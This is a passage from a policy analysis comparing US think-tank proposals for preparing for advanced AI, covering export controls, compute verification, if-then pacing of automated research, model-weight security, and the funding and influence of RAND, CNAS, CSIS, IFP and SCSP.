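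Egan and colleagues start from the fact that AI companies understand advanced AI far better than the government does. The companies, for their part, lack the expertise and the commercial incentive to manage risks to national security. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* therefore asks the government to build three capacities:

- situational awareness, meaning the ability to notice what new systems can do
- policy agility, meaning the ability to change rules quickly when the evidence changes
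- incident response, meaning the ability to contain the damage when something goes wrong

To improve situational awareness, they want CAISI to lead the government's work on AI risks and to have enough money to do it. They would keep information sharing voluntary for now, while CAISI and the White House science office write a plan to make disclosure and testing compulsory if the voluntary system proves inadequate.

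Keeping a mandatory rule in reserve takes little effort and spares companies a burden that may be unnecessary. But officials would have to notice that the voluntary system had failed, which is hard because a company that hides a worrying test result looks the same from outside as a company that has none. Egan and colleagues partly address this by asking Congress to protect whistleblowers. Fist and colleagues go further and want the law to require disclosure from the start, though only about how companies manage risk. Companies would choose whether to publish information about the science and their own progress.

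The proposals on incidents are practical. AI companies would help update the government's cyber response playbooks, and officials, companies and nonprofits would hold regular exercises together. After each serious incident, someone would review what went wrong. Egan and colleagues also propose discussing how to handle incidents with other countries, "including adversaries". Such talks would be a modest form of negotiation with Beijing that doesn't require either side to slow down.

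They argue that preparation also protects the industry. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear energy for decades, and an AI disaster could provoke a similar reaction. IFP makes the same argument about proposals to ban new data centers. The argument should appeal to people who care mainly about American leadership, though it works less well for disasters so severe that nobody could mount a backlash afterward.

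In a second CNAS report, *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers whose models could threaten American security. He argues that officials should judge these models by what they can do instead of fixating on how far behind they are. He writes that a ranking encourages complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks.

This is sound, because a Chinese model that can help shut down a power grid endangers the grid even if an American model is a year ahead. Remler therefore wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, and the Energy Department to run classified tests. By June 2026, Commerce had published only three assessments, all weeks or months late. Testers cannot find every dangerous capability in three days, so the first assessment would have to be provisional.

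### IFP's 23 measures

Fist and colleagues set five conditions for a good measure. It should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should be cheap, or useful for other reasons, if automated research never becomes dangerous. It should not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, and it should not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. The 23 measures cover seven areas:

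- transparency about automated research, including incident reports and the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave
- government expertise, mainly through a CAISI with 184 staff and direct access to senior officials
- guidelines for managing very fast improvements in AI
- technology for verifying how others use their computing power
- resilience, such as using AI to repair open-source software and spending $80 million a year to detect new pathogens early
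- a longer American lead, through export controls, better security, more electricity and more data centers
- cooperation with China and with the countries that have national AI institutes

The "low-regret" label fits funding CAISI better than it fits tightening export controls. An $84 million budget for CAISI is tiny by federal standards, and its experts would be useful whatever happened. Tighter export controls reduce American and allied companies' sales and could help provoke a crisis like the one in RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario. A government might accept these drawbacks, but it could later regret that decision.

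The argument for tighter controls begins with a gap between making chips and using them. According to Fist and colleagues, American restrictions on chipmaking tools have given the United States 50 to 100 times China's capacity to produce AI computing power. Yet the United States has only about ten times as much computing power available, because China gets American chips in four ways:

- Washington has approved some sales, including Nvidia's H200.
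- Smugglers bring in others.
- Foreign factories may make chips for Chinese buyers that hide behind companies in third countries.
- Chinese developers rent the most powerful chips through cloud services abroad.

Closing these gaps and tightening the rules on chipmaking tools could raise the American advantage in computing power to well over 100 times. Fist and colleagues think this would add several months to a lead they put at about eight months. Stopping "adversarial distillation", in which Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, might add another seven, according to an industry estimate. Fist and colleagues say the lead could exceed two years in the best case.

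To reach that best case, chip controls would have to add more than nine months to the 15 that come from the present lead (8) and stopping distillation (7). That is a generous reading of "several", and the estimate for distillation comes from an industry with an interest in stopping it. A lead of around a year and a half seems a more reasonable target if the policies work.

The Institute for Progress foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals, calls export controls a crucial tool but says they "can't maintain our advantage forever". It recommends that the United States use the time these controls provide to develop defensive technologies before the dangerous ones spread, because the order in which inventions arrive can matter as much as the inventions themselves.

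Verification is the least developed part of the program. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on it. One method is to meter a data center's electricity, since training a model and running a finished one usually draw power in different patterns. Another is to re-run a random sample of the computations and check that they match what the owner declared. Suppose inspectors re-run 1 percent of all jobs, and a cheater hides 300 forbidden ones among them. The chance that inspectors pick at least one is

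1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Checking a small sample can therefore deter a large violation, as with tax audits. The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognize a forbidden job and that the cheater has no secret data center. Fist and colleagues want intelligence agencies to use satellites, heat sensors and records of chip sales to look for hidden data centers.

They also propose a contest in which teams run small computing clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. Prizes would go to teams that cheat undetected or prove that another team cheated. This is a good way to find weak methods early, although a national intelligence service would presumably be more skilled at cheating than the contestants.

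### How if-then pacing would work

"Pacing the Frontier" does not specify what pacing automated research would involve. Fist and colleagues propose that companies could continue this research unless it crosses an agreed danger threshold, in which case they would shift people and chips from it to safer uses.

One possible threshold would be an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, such as RSA. An invented case shows how the process might go:

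1. CAISI consults AI companies, chipmakers and outside testers. It then publishes guidelines that include the encryption threshold and a plan for what to do if a system crosses it.
2. A company's models, working mostly by themselves, discover a fast way to break RSA. The company reports this to the government.
3. CAISI and the National Security Agency confirm that the method works. The threshold has been crossed, so officials and the company consider moving resources.
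4. The company has 100,000 chips, 60,000 of them doing automated research. It moves 25,000 of those to finding and replacing vulnerable encryption, and 15,000 to serving customers with older models. The other 20,000 continue the research.
5. Once banks and network operators have installed new encryption, the company moves the chips back.

Fist and colleagues offer this threshold and three other kinds as illustrations. One would limit how fast models improve. Another would apply if AI could design and make an effective biological weapon with cheap commercial equipment. A third would depend on how much harm misaligned systems had caused over some period.

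Even paced research could be very fast. If full automation would otherwise produce ten years of progress in one, and a threshold held it to four, AI would still improve four times as quickly as it does now. (These speeds are also invented.)

The approach also lets people with different forecasts agree on a policy. Those who think automated research will soon stall can accept a strict threshold because they don't expect anyone to reach it, while those who expect an intelligence explosion get a plan in advance. This is the proposal's main attraction, and an advantage over policies that require everyone to accept the same date for AGI.

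The "then" part is weaker than the "if" part. Crossing a threshold would only trigger "consideration" of a shift in resources, and the report recommends guidelines without asking anyone to commit to them. It mentions incentives for companies to move their chips but doesn't say how large they would need to be. A company whose automated research was about to put it far ahead of its competitors would need a very large incentive.

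Time would also be short. Fist and colleagues cite an estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months. If officials took six months to confirm a breach and agree on a response, capabilities would meanwhile have grown by a factor of

2^(6/5) ≈ 2.3.

A threshold therefore has to be reached well before the danger it guards against arises. The encryption example arguably comes too late, since a thief who copied the method could use it at once.

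Moving chips toward customers makes sense if customers use older models or the new model has reliable safeguards. But if the new model is itself the hazard, running more copies of it for the public would increase the danger.

Resilience can delay the point at which a government has to pace AI development. If banks could replace their encryption in a week, a code-breaking model would be less alarming, and the threshold for pacing could be higher. IFP's resilience measures serve much the same purpose as Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, which aims to make a rival's breakthrough survivable. But IFP names particular projects and agencies, so a member of Congress could start funding them without first accepting a theory of deterrence.

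### The dispute over a Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) invoked the atomic bomb before SCSP did. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of economic ties with China. The commission's annual report of November 2024 made 32 recommendations, and the first, according to MeriTalk, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission meant systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* adds that leading AI companies would receive long-term contracts and funding. Its headline overstates Congress's role, since the commission only advises Congress.

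Commissioner Michael Kuiken gave the basic argument in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said that everyone seems to be heading toward AGI and that it is critical for the United States to be "the first mover". SCSP adds that China is better organized for the contest. In early 2025 it found no American counterpart to Beijing's two AGI institutes. The most ambitious American effort it found was a $2 billion Pentagon research campaign announced more than six years earlier. A national program could also get power and permits faster than a company, and protect its secrets better.

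The strongest reason for doubt is that private companies are already doing the work. Egan and colleagues point out that private companies have dominated recent AI, whereas government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology. Four American companies alone expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025, 160 times the cost of the Pentagon campaign. The private sector also owned almost 94 percent of the AI computing power in the United States. A separate government project would either be small by comparison or have to take chips and researchers from the leading companies.

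Supporters can reply that the commission wanted to pay those companies, not replace them. This answers the objection but makes the project much less like the original, because the government would be a large customer offering money, priority and security to firms that were already racing. It could provide most of this without a national AGI project. IFP, for example, makes separate proposals for faster permits, more electricity and a secure government facility for sensitive models.

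A national project might also provoke China, as Mitre warned. SCSP would presumably answer that China is already racing, so an American announcement would change little. But Stokes found that AGI was not yet the guiding aim of Chinese AI, and a highly publicized American program could make it one. Quiet contracts would be less likely to do so than a program named after the Manhattan Project.

The choice of historical model also matters. The foreword from the Institute for Progress treats the Manhattan Project as one of three ways the United States has shaped a technology. In the Manhattan Project, the government classified and centralized the research, then later tried to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. In the Human Genome Project, it built tools and data that everyone could use. In Operation Warp Speed, it sped up work on a defense and had a vaccine in nine months. The foreword concludes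 that general-purpose AI probably needs a mixture of these approaches. SCSP also borrows from Warp Speed, but it applies the program's chain of command to a different goal.

A program to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task has no clear endpoint, so officials could keep extending it for years. The scientists at Los Alamos, by contrast, knew what they were trying to build and could test whether it worked. The case for public money is much stronger for specific things that companies underprovide, such as security and defenses against misuse, than for AGI as a whole.

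The commission's public emphasis has changed since 2024. In its 2025 report, it asked for a large effort to stay ahead of China in quantum technology and AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Its top recommendation was a single agency for export controls and sanctions, according to Lokmat Times' *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Another priority, on the race in AI and other technologies, was in a classified annex, so the public can't tell whether it repeated the AGI proposal.

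USCC's March 2026 working paper *Two Loops* restates the commission's definition of AGI but describes a different risk, from China's industrial AI. Chinese factories that use open AI models collect data that China can use to improve its industrial AI, and this depends less and less on advanced hardware. Even successful controls on training chips might not stop China from gaining an advantage this way.

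The commission published its next report on November 18, 2026, with 30 recommendations, ten of them priorities. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a news story, names AI, chips and data security as its main themes. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the commission credits export restrictions for much of America's remaining advantage in computing power and describes how Chinese companies use Nvidia chips remotely through data centers in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued a rule against such remote use the same week.

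A commission can worry about chips and still want an AGI project, so none of this amounts to a retraction. SCSP's call for moonshots is also nearly two years old, and the administration it addressed has since published an AI Action Plan that leaves AGI out. Neither proposal reliably shows what its sponsors would ask for today.

### Why the programs disagree

The dispute over a national project is mostly about how much a country would gain by reaching AGI first. SCSP writes that the right measures could secure American dominance "for the next century". If that is true, several expensive programs and a set of attack options are easy to justify. If Stokes is right that a country could fail to convert AGI into power, being first is worth less. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise disagreed over the same question.

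Some of the recommendations don't depend on winning a race to AGI. CAISI would still need experts, and hospitals would still need warning of new diseases, even if everyone were convinced that the second country to reach AGI would catch up within a year and suffer no lasting harm. SCSP's moonshots and Stokes's plan to steal Chinese AGI would then lose most of their purpose, because waiting would be safer.

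Timelines matter most for measures that take years. According to a government review that Fist and colleagues cite, a new transmission line takes about ten years to plan, permit and build. A line begun in 2026 would open around 2036, which is within RAND Europe's range for AGI but too late to help on Christiano's forecast. The country would probably want the electricity either way. Export controls, by contrast, work best if AGI comes soon, while China still can't make enough advanced chips. A long wait gives Chinese chipmakers time to catch up.

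Negotiation is harder to classify, because short timelines make an agreement both more urgent and harder to verify. This may be why IFP wants intelligence agencies to prepare their own ways of monitoring Chinese computing power, in case the two governments need a deal before better methods are ready.

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same forecasts. Consider the cost of delay. The Institute for Progress foreword cites an estimate that a set of achievable medical technologies, such as better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, would save about 3.6 million lives a year. Suppose that slowing AI delayed all of them by one year. If the danger were a catastrophe that killed 10 million people, the delay would save more lives than it cost only if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than

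3.6 million / 10 million = 36 percentage points.

If the danger were the death of all 8 billion people, a cut of 0.045 percentage points would be enough. An even smaller cut would be enough for someone who also counts the generations that would never be born. IFP's version of pacing is meant to avoid this choice by moving chips toward uses such as medicine, and it may largely succeed if the danger comes from a narrow kind of research.

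The recommendations also reflect different values about who should hold the power that AGI brings, and better forecasts would not settle that disagreement. SCSP's memo is mainly about making sure that an American holds it. Fist and colleagues worry about an American company that keeps its best models to itself and becomes too powerful, and about a regulator that favors a few firms. Someone who fears Beijing most will tolerate closer ties between companies and government than someone who fears concentrated power anywhere.

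### Security for model weights

The programs come closest to agreement on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. SCSP wants clear rules for guarding them, and Fist and colleagues want the military, the intelligence agencies and CAISI to write security guidelines and test them in a government facility. RAND has already developed guidelines for data centers at Security Levels 4 and 5, the two highest on its scale, which should withstand attacks by capable states. IFP says AI companies currently can't prevent state-backed theft of their weights.

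Good security helps almost every strategy. A country that wants to win the race needs it because anyone who steals the weights gets the result of the whole effort. Pacing AI also requires it, because a rival could run a stolen model without respecting any threshold. A criminal with a stolen model could also remove its safeguards.

It also seems affordable, at least on a small scale. Fist and colleagues cite a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a trial facility and $277 million to $345 million for a full-size one. Even the higher figure is about a tenth of 1 percent of what the four large companies planned to invest in 2025. But these facilities would run finished models. Training a frontier model takes a far larger data center, and no commercial one is close to Level 5, so protecting the whole industry would cost much more.

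Security also conflicts with verification. Meters, inspectors and inspection software give an attacker more ways in, so Fist and colleagues recommend two separate facilities, one as secure as possible and one that outsiders can fully check. Governments would not have that option for a working frontier data center under an agreement with China, so they would have to decide how much access to give inspectors at the sites where a theft would do the most damage.

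## Financial disclosures and the question of influence

Some of these recommendations would make or lose companies a lot of money, so it matters who funds the institutes. Tighter export controls would cost Nvidia sales and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and SCSP's moonshots could bring contracts to AI companies and defense firms. All five institutes disclose some information about their funding, but the level of detail varies widely.

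### The money behind RAND's AGI center

RAND took in $469.7 million in its 2025 fiscal year, according to its *How We're Funded* page. Federal agencies supplied $334.2 million of that, or 71 percent, including $184.9 million from the Defense Department and other national security agencies. Contributions and foundation grants came to $91.4 million, or 19 percent. Private companies paid $2.9 million. Microsoft, through its Dutch arm, is the only big AI developer among the larger corporate clients.

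RAND pays for its AGI center partly from operating income, which presumably includes fees from federal contracts, so taxpayers may indirectly pay for some of the center's work. RAND says its donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations", but its funding statement for the center does not include a budget.

RAND also names 19 philanthropic supporters of the center's parent division but does not say how much each gave. The supporters include Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures, Jaan Tallinn (who helped build Skype and now funds work on AI safety) and Longview, which advises large donors. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who are also the main funders of Coefficient Giving.

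Coefficient Giving's own records fill in some of the amounts. In October 2023, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation*, he divided the money among four uses:

- a training program in technology policy
- RAND's graduate school
- a new research center on China
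- a fund for research on emerging technology and security

The funder made three more gifts, of $6 million, $5 million and $2.5 million, also for Matheny to spend as he chose. It had made an earlier gift in April 2023. That gift was probably about $5.5 million, since Senator Ted Cruz later put the 2023 total at $16 million. The five gifts would then total about $29.5 million.

None of the four uses mentions AGI. Mitre and Predd started RAND's AGI initiative two months after the October gift, and the research fund could have paid for some of their work, but the grant record doesn't show whether it did.

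A discretionary gift gives the funder little say over any single study, but the funder still chooses whose judgment to back. Open Philanthropy made the $2.5 million gift under its program on potential risks from advanced AI, explaining that it had been "impressed with Matheny's past work on technology and security". It could reasonably expect Matheny to spend the money on questions it cared about without telling him to.

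### Corporate and government donors at CNAS and CSIS

CNAS and CSIS take much more corporate money. Both list donors in bands, such as $100,000 to $249,999, so adding up the bottom of each donor's band gives a minimum total for each category of donor. The table does this for the supporters CNAS listed for the year to September 2023 and for those in CSIS's *Corporations* and *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* lists. The CSIS lists cover gifts of at least $5,000 in the year to September 2025, according to CSIS's *Our Donors*. The sorting is approximate because some companies fit more than one category.

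| Kind of money | CNAS, year to September 2023 | CSIS, year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense companies | At least $0.9 million, led by Northrop Grumman | At least $1.7 million, led by General Atomics, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX |
| Technology companies | At least $1 million, led by Google's charitable arm | At least $1.6 million, led by Amazon and Qualcomm |
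| Foreign governments and their agencies | At least $0.9 million, led by Japan and South Korea | At least $1.2 million, led by Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| US government | At least $0.8 million, mostly from the Defense Department | At least $0.25 million |

The true totals could be several times higher, because the top band has no ceiling. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 400372* (2026) reports that CSIS spent $2.12 million in federal awards that year, more than eight times the minimum in the table.

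Both lists include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but neither includes OpenAI or Anthropic. Nvidia gave CSIS between $50,000 and $99,999. The governments of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates each gave CSIS between $100,000 and $249,999.

CSIS's largest known gift for AI work came from one of its trustees, Romesh Wadhwani, who founded several software and AI companies. CSIS (2023) announced in April that he had committed $5 million to start the center named after him. CSIS's *Financial Information* says that the sponsor of any project will be named on the publication's page. This is more useful to someone reading a single report than a long list of donors.

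CNAS also receives philanthropic funding. Open Philanthropy was in the top band of CNAS's 2023 donor list, at $500,000 or more, and under its new name it sponsors the AI security project. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, which compiles tax filings, lists Good Ventures as CNAS's largest recorded grantmaker, at $3.5 million.

Some of the money is hard to trace. CSET, the Georgetown research center, gave CNAS between $250,000 and $499,999 in the same year. CSET had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding at the time, according to Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Some of what looks like university money on CNAS's list may therefore have come from Open Philanthropy, which CNAS lists separately.

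Another of CNAS's top donors was Schwab Charitable Fund, which manages donor-advised funds. People put money into such a fund and later suggest where it should go, and the recipient's donor list may show only the fund's manager. RAND's donors include several such managers. RAND says that Coefficient Giving recommended one gift from the National Philanthropic Trust, but it doesn't say who recommended another from the same trust.

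### Who pays for IFP and SCSP

The Institute for Progress (IFP) doesn't accept donations from corporations or foreign governments, according to its *Progress is a policy choice*. IFP names as supporters the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Open Philanthropy, Arnold Ventures, the Smith Richardson Foundation, and Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. It says the vast majority of its money isn't tied to a project.

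The page gives no amounts, but the funder's records again supply them. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* records a grant of $2,215,000 in October 2021, over a year and a half. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress General Support* records three more, totaling $9,341,660 over three years. IFP had also received $480,000 by July 2022 from the Future Fund, the philanthropy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to EA Forum's *Institute for Progress*.

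The three later grants average about $3.1 million a year. IFP's expenses in 2024 were about $3.6 million, according to Siviq, another compiler of tax filings. If the grants covered that year, one funder supplied the equivalent of about

3.1 / 3.6 ≈ 86 percent

of what IFP spent. The filing itself would not reveal this, since it shows revenue of only $1.1 million for 2024. One likely reason is that nonprofits often record a grant of several years in the year they receive the promise. IFP therefore probably depends on Coefficient Giving far more than RAND or CNAS does, even though its rule against corporate money makes it look like the most independent of the three.

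SCSP has had the closest ties to a single donor, Eric Schmidt. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) describes it as a private foundation and a subsidiary of another, the Schmidt Innovation Fund. Cause IQ's *Program areas at The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation* lists SCSP among that fund's programs. Kindora's *The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation* reports that the fund has about $1.6 billion in assets and gives away about $229 million a year. How much of this goes to SCSP is harder to find, though American private foundations have to file public tax returns. Schmidt chairs SCSP, so his interest in its work is at least easy to see.

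### The 2023 dispute over RAND

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Its fourth section required companies developing the most powerful models to report on their training and the results of safety tests. That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped write it.

According to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, the report described RAND researchers as key influences on the order's requirements and said RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy. It also called Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, well-known effective altruists. Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good, and many consider AI a possible cause of global catastrophe. VentureBeat added that Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Daniela Amodei,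 the president of Anthropic.

On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House science committee and its subcommittees, from both parties, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to ask how it would fund and oversee its new AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023). *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), the signatories' announcement from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, presents the letter as a matter of care in awarding research money.

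Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent Matheny a letter on September 13, 2024, giving him two weeks to explain RAND's role and identify everyone who had worked on the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the fourth section. According to Cruz, Matheny had openly said that RAND helped with the drafting, and a RAND spokesperson later described its part as initial recommendations for some provisions. These accounts differ mainly on how much RAND wrote.

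Cruz also pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee that September. This is good evidence that officials listened to RAND, or at least agreed with it, but weaker evidence that gifts influenced RAND's recommendations. Alstott testified on September 19, before the $10.5 million gift in October, so receiving that gift can't have influenced his testimony. However, RAND had already received the April gift and might have hoped for another.

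Parts of the letter are poorly supported. Cruz calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI, although most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz was, however, a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Cruz also wrote that Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, but his source was an announcement from a year earlier, which couldn't show that Matheny was still a member. Even former membership would be a closer tie to the company than a grant from one of its investors, so Cruz should have asked about it directly.

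Critics on the left objected to the same network for a different reason. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) argues that think tanks linked to effective altruism used their access to the White House to push a hawkish line on China, by presenting AI as a new arms race. Cruz thought they wanted to control American AI companies. A funder could want both, and IFP's report does combine export controls with domestic safety rules. The two critics identified the same donor despite their opposite politics, but people who dislike a policy often look for a donor behind it.

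### Scrutiny in 2025 and 2026

The Washington Examiner wrote about Matheny again in April 2026, using documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They concern his time in the White House, from March 2021 to June 2022, when he brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, which Matheny had founded. Buchanan later became one of the main architects of the controls on chip exports to China, a policy Anthropic also supported. He told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

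The article sensibly cautions that donors often support people who already agree with them. It also reports that Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, then reportedly worth around $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer profits personally from the stake, but a charity that holds it will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, so the move doesn't entirely remove the connection.

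CNAS has faced questions about foreign money. Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a think tank that favors military restraint, says that gifts from the UAE have come with conditions, and cites a $250,000 payment to CNAS in 2016. The payment came years before CNAS published its current work on AGI and is weak evidence about that work, but it shows that a written policy of independence needs checking against particular contracts.

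The Defense Department has also put pressure on think tanks, some of which it funds. In 2026 it announced limits on its ties with CNAS and several others, including a ban on service members attending certain programs, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*. The threat of losing the department's support may affect what staff are willing to write about the department, even at an institute that has many sources of money and can afford to lose one.

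### Do institutes with the same funder agree?

Coefficient Giving has paid for work at RAND, CNAS and IFP. If its funding determined their conclusions, the three should recommend much the same things, so comparing their recommendations is a rough test of its influence.

They do agree on a good deal. CNAS and IFP authors want more money for CAISI, RAND and IFP want better protection for model weights, and Stokes and IFP favor strict export controls. But SCSP, whose money comes from Schmidt, also wants strict export controls and better-protected weights. People worried about China could easily arrive at these views without a common donor.

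The think tanks' disagreements are more informative. They differ enough that a funder with a fixed program in mind would not have got consistent support for it. RAND has a center for AGI, while a CNAS author told policymakers to stop obsessing over it. Stokes wants to rehearse stopping a Chinese AGI project, but Mazarr, writing for RAND, doubts that threats of sabotage are credible. IFP and CNAS authors differ over whether disclosure should be compulsory. IFP also wants a way to pace automated research, whereas RAND's Rideout strategy doesn't try to slow AI.

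Agreement on popular ideas proves especially little. Suppose that 80 percent of independent institutes would ask for a stronger CAISI, and 95 percent of institutes that tailor their advice to a funder worried about AI. (These figures are invented.) Someone who starts with even odds on whether an institute tailors its advice, and then sees it ask for a stronger CAISI, should raise the chance only to

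0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

A rarer recommendation reveals more. If 10 percent of independent institutes and 40 percent of the others would propose a plan for pacing AI research, the same calculation gives

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80.

That reasoning makes IFP's support for pacing the most suspicious item on the list, even though its grants came from Open Philanthropy's innovation policy program, which aims to speed up scientific progress. The same IFP report also recommends more data centers and more electricity. The calculation leaves out a third possibility, that the funder picked an institute whose staff already held these views.

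Corporate donations allow a similar test of influence, because some recommendations go against the donors' interests. CNAS's supporters in 2023 included Qualcomm, Intel, SK hynix and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which all benefit from selling chips abroad, yet CNAS authors have argued for keeping advanced chips from China. CSIS's donors include Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would presumably benefit from fewer state AI laws. In December 2025, however, the director of CSIS's Wadhwani center published a commentary arguing that targeting those laws "undermines, rather than advances" American leadership in technology, according to CSIS's listing.

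These cases suggest that companies can't simply buy a think tank's opinion. Funding could still have subtler effects, since an institute that publishes one report its donors dislike may have decided against writing others. CNAS also has a large philanthropic donor whose project includes research on governing computing hardware, so it received money from both sides of the argument over chips.

### Schmidt's disagreement with SCSP

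SCSP is a simpler case because its dominant backer, Eric Schmidt, has published his opinions. In January 2025, SCSP asked the incoming administration for several AGI moonshots. Two months later, Schmidt argued in a paper with Hendrycks and Wang against a Manhattan Project for AGI, on the grounds that rivals would sabotage it or strike first.

The conflict between the two documents makes it less likely that Schmidt dictated SCSP's conclusions. Perhaps the staff wrote the memo they believed in and Schmidt, their chair, let them. He may have changed his mind between the two documents, or accepted a compromise with his co-authors. The documents also conflict less than their headlines suggest. SCSP wanted several programs run with industry, not one secret government project, though a computing cluster on a military base could look much the same to Beijing.

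Both documents recommend that the United States prepare to disrupt a rival's AGI, and both assume that advanced AI will decide the contest between the United States and China. Schmidt and his staff disagreed about how to act on that assumption.

A founder's influence would be hardest to detect in the premise of a think tank's work. Schmidt had led the NSCAI, and according to *Working the Refs*, a critique by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, he took most of its staff with him to SCSP. Because he had already worked with them for three years, his views could shape their memos with little need for him to edit them.

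### Influence over questions and hiring

The evidence that money affects which questions researchers ask is much stronger, and most of it comes from the institutes themselves. RAND says it relies on philanthropy for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients. Matheny used part of the October 2023 gift for a new center on China. CSIS says Wadhwani's $5 million made its AI center possible. MeriTalk quoted him as saying at the launch that China was ahead in using AI. The center now studies how the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies can adopt AI faster. His views probably didn't determine that agenda, since many people in Washington shared them, but the center might not exist without his gift.

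This kind of influence isn't necessarily bad. Government clients seldom pay for studies of a technology that doesn't exist yet, so without donors there might be very little AGI contingency analysis. The drawback is that a few wealthy people help decide which dangers experts study. Officials who hear about AGI from three institutes may also assume that concern is broad, even when all three have received money from the same source.

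Donors can also affect who does the work. Two of Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND paid partly for training in technology policy, and people who come through such programs may share their funder's sense of what is urgent. Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* lists a related effect, "perspective filtering", with censorship among the strings that can come with funding. Filtering can occur even when every researcher writes exactly what they believe, if the institute has already chosen researchers whose beliefs suit its funders.

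Donors can also gain access, which would not show in a report's conclusions. CNAS offers its corporate partners access to its network of experts and a part in shaping policy conversations. A defense company may value a meeting with a former official more than favorable treatment in a paper.

A donor list shows who gave money, but it can't by itself establish whether the money influenced a think tank's research. A gift that follows a report the donor agrees with may be a reward, a coincidence or a decision the donor made after reading the work carefully. A list without AI companies doesn't prove independence either, because researchers may hope for a future grant or a job at a company that has never funded their institute.

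Changes in funding would be better evidence. If a donor left and an institute's advice on AI stayed the same, that would count against influence over findings, though the institute might still employ staff recruited with the donor's money. The proposals that an institute rejected or couldn't fund would be more useful for understanding its choice of questions. RAND's eight futures, for example, leave out a technical plateau, and the public record gives no sign that a donor asked for that. But nobody outside RAND can tell whether a researcher proposed studying a plateau, or whether any donor would have paid for it.

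## Testimony, staff and law as channels to government

The institutes' research affects policy only if someone in government reads it, hears about it or once worked on it, and some of these routes leave far more evidence than others.

### How the advice travels

RAND has the most direct route to government. The government sponsors of its FFRDCs agree on research questions with RAND and receive the results, and officials have a reason to read studies they asked for. RAND's AGI center is outside the FFRDCs, so it has no such sponsor and has to find an audience the way the other institutes do.

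One way think tanks reach government is by testifying before Congress. A committee picks a topic and invites witnesses, who submit written statements, speak for a few minutes and answer questions. An invitation often means that someone on the committee or its staff already wanted to hear the argument. The main example on AGI is Mitre's testimony in March 2025. SCSP's Bajraktari submitted a written statement to one of the closed AI forums that four senators, including Mike Rounds of South Dakota, organized in 2023.

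Agencies also ask the public for advice. IFP answered one such request on March 15, 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. The first page of its response has a notice that the government may reuse the contents "without attribution", so an official could properly copy a paragraph into the plan without outsiders knowing its source.

Private briefings and exercises leave even less evidence of their influence. SCSP sends memos to officials, IFP briefs congressional staff, and RAND and CSIS have run exercises with players from government and Congress. If a player later asks a sharper question at a hearing, there will probably be no document linking it to the exercise.

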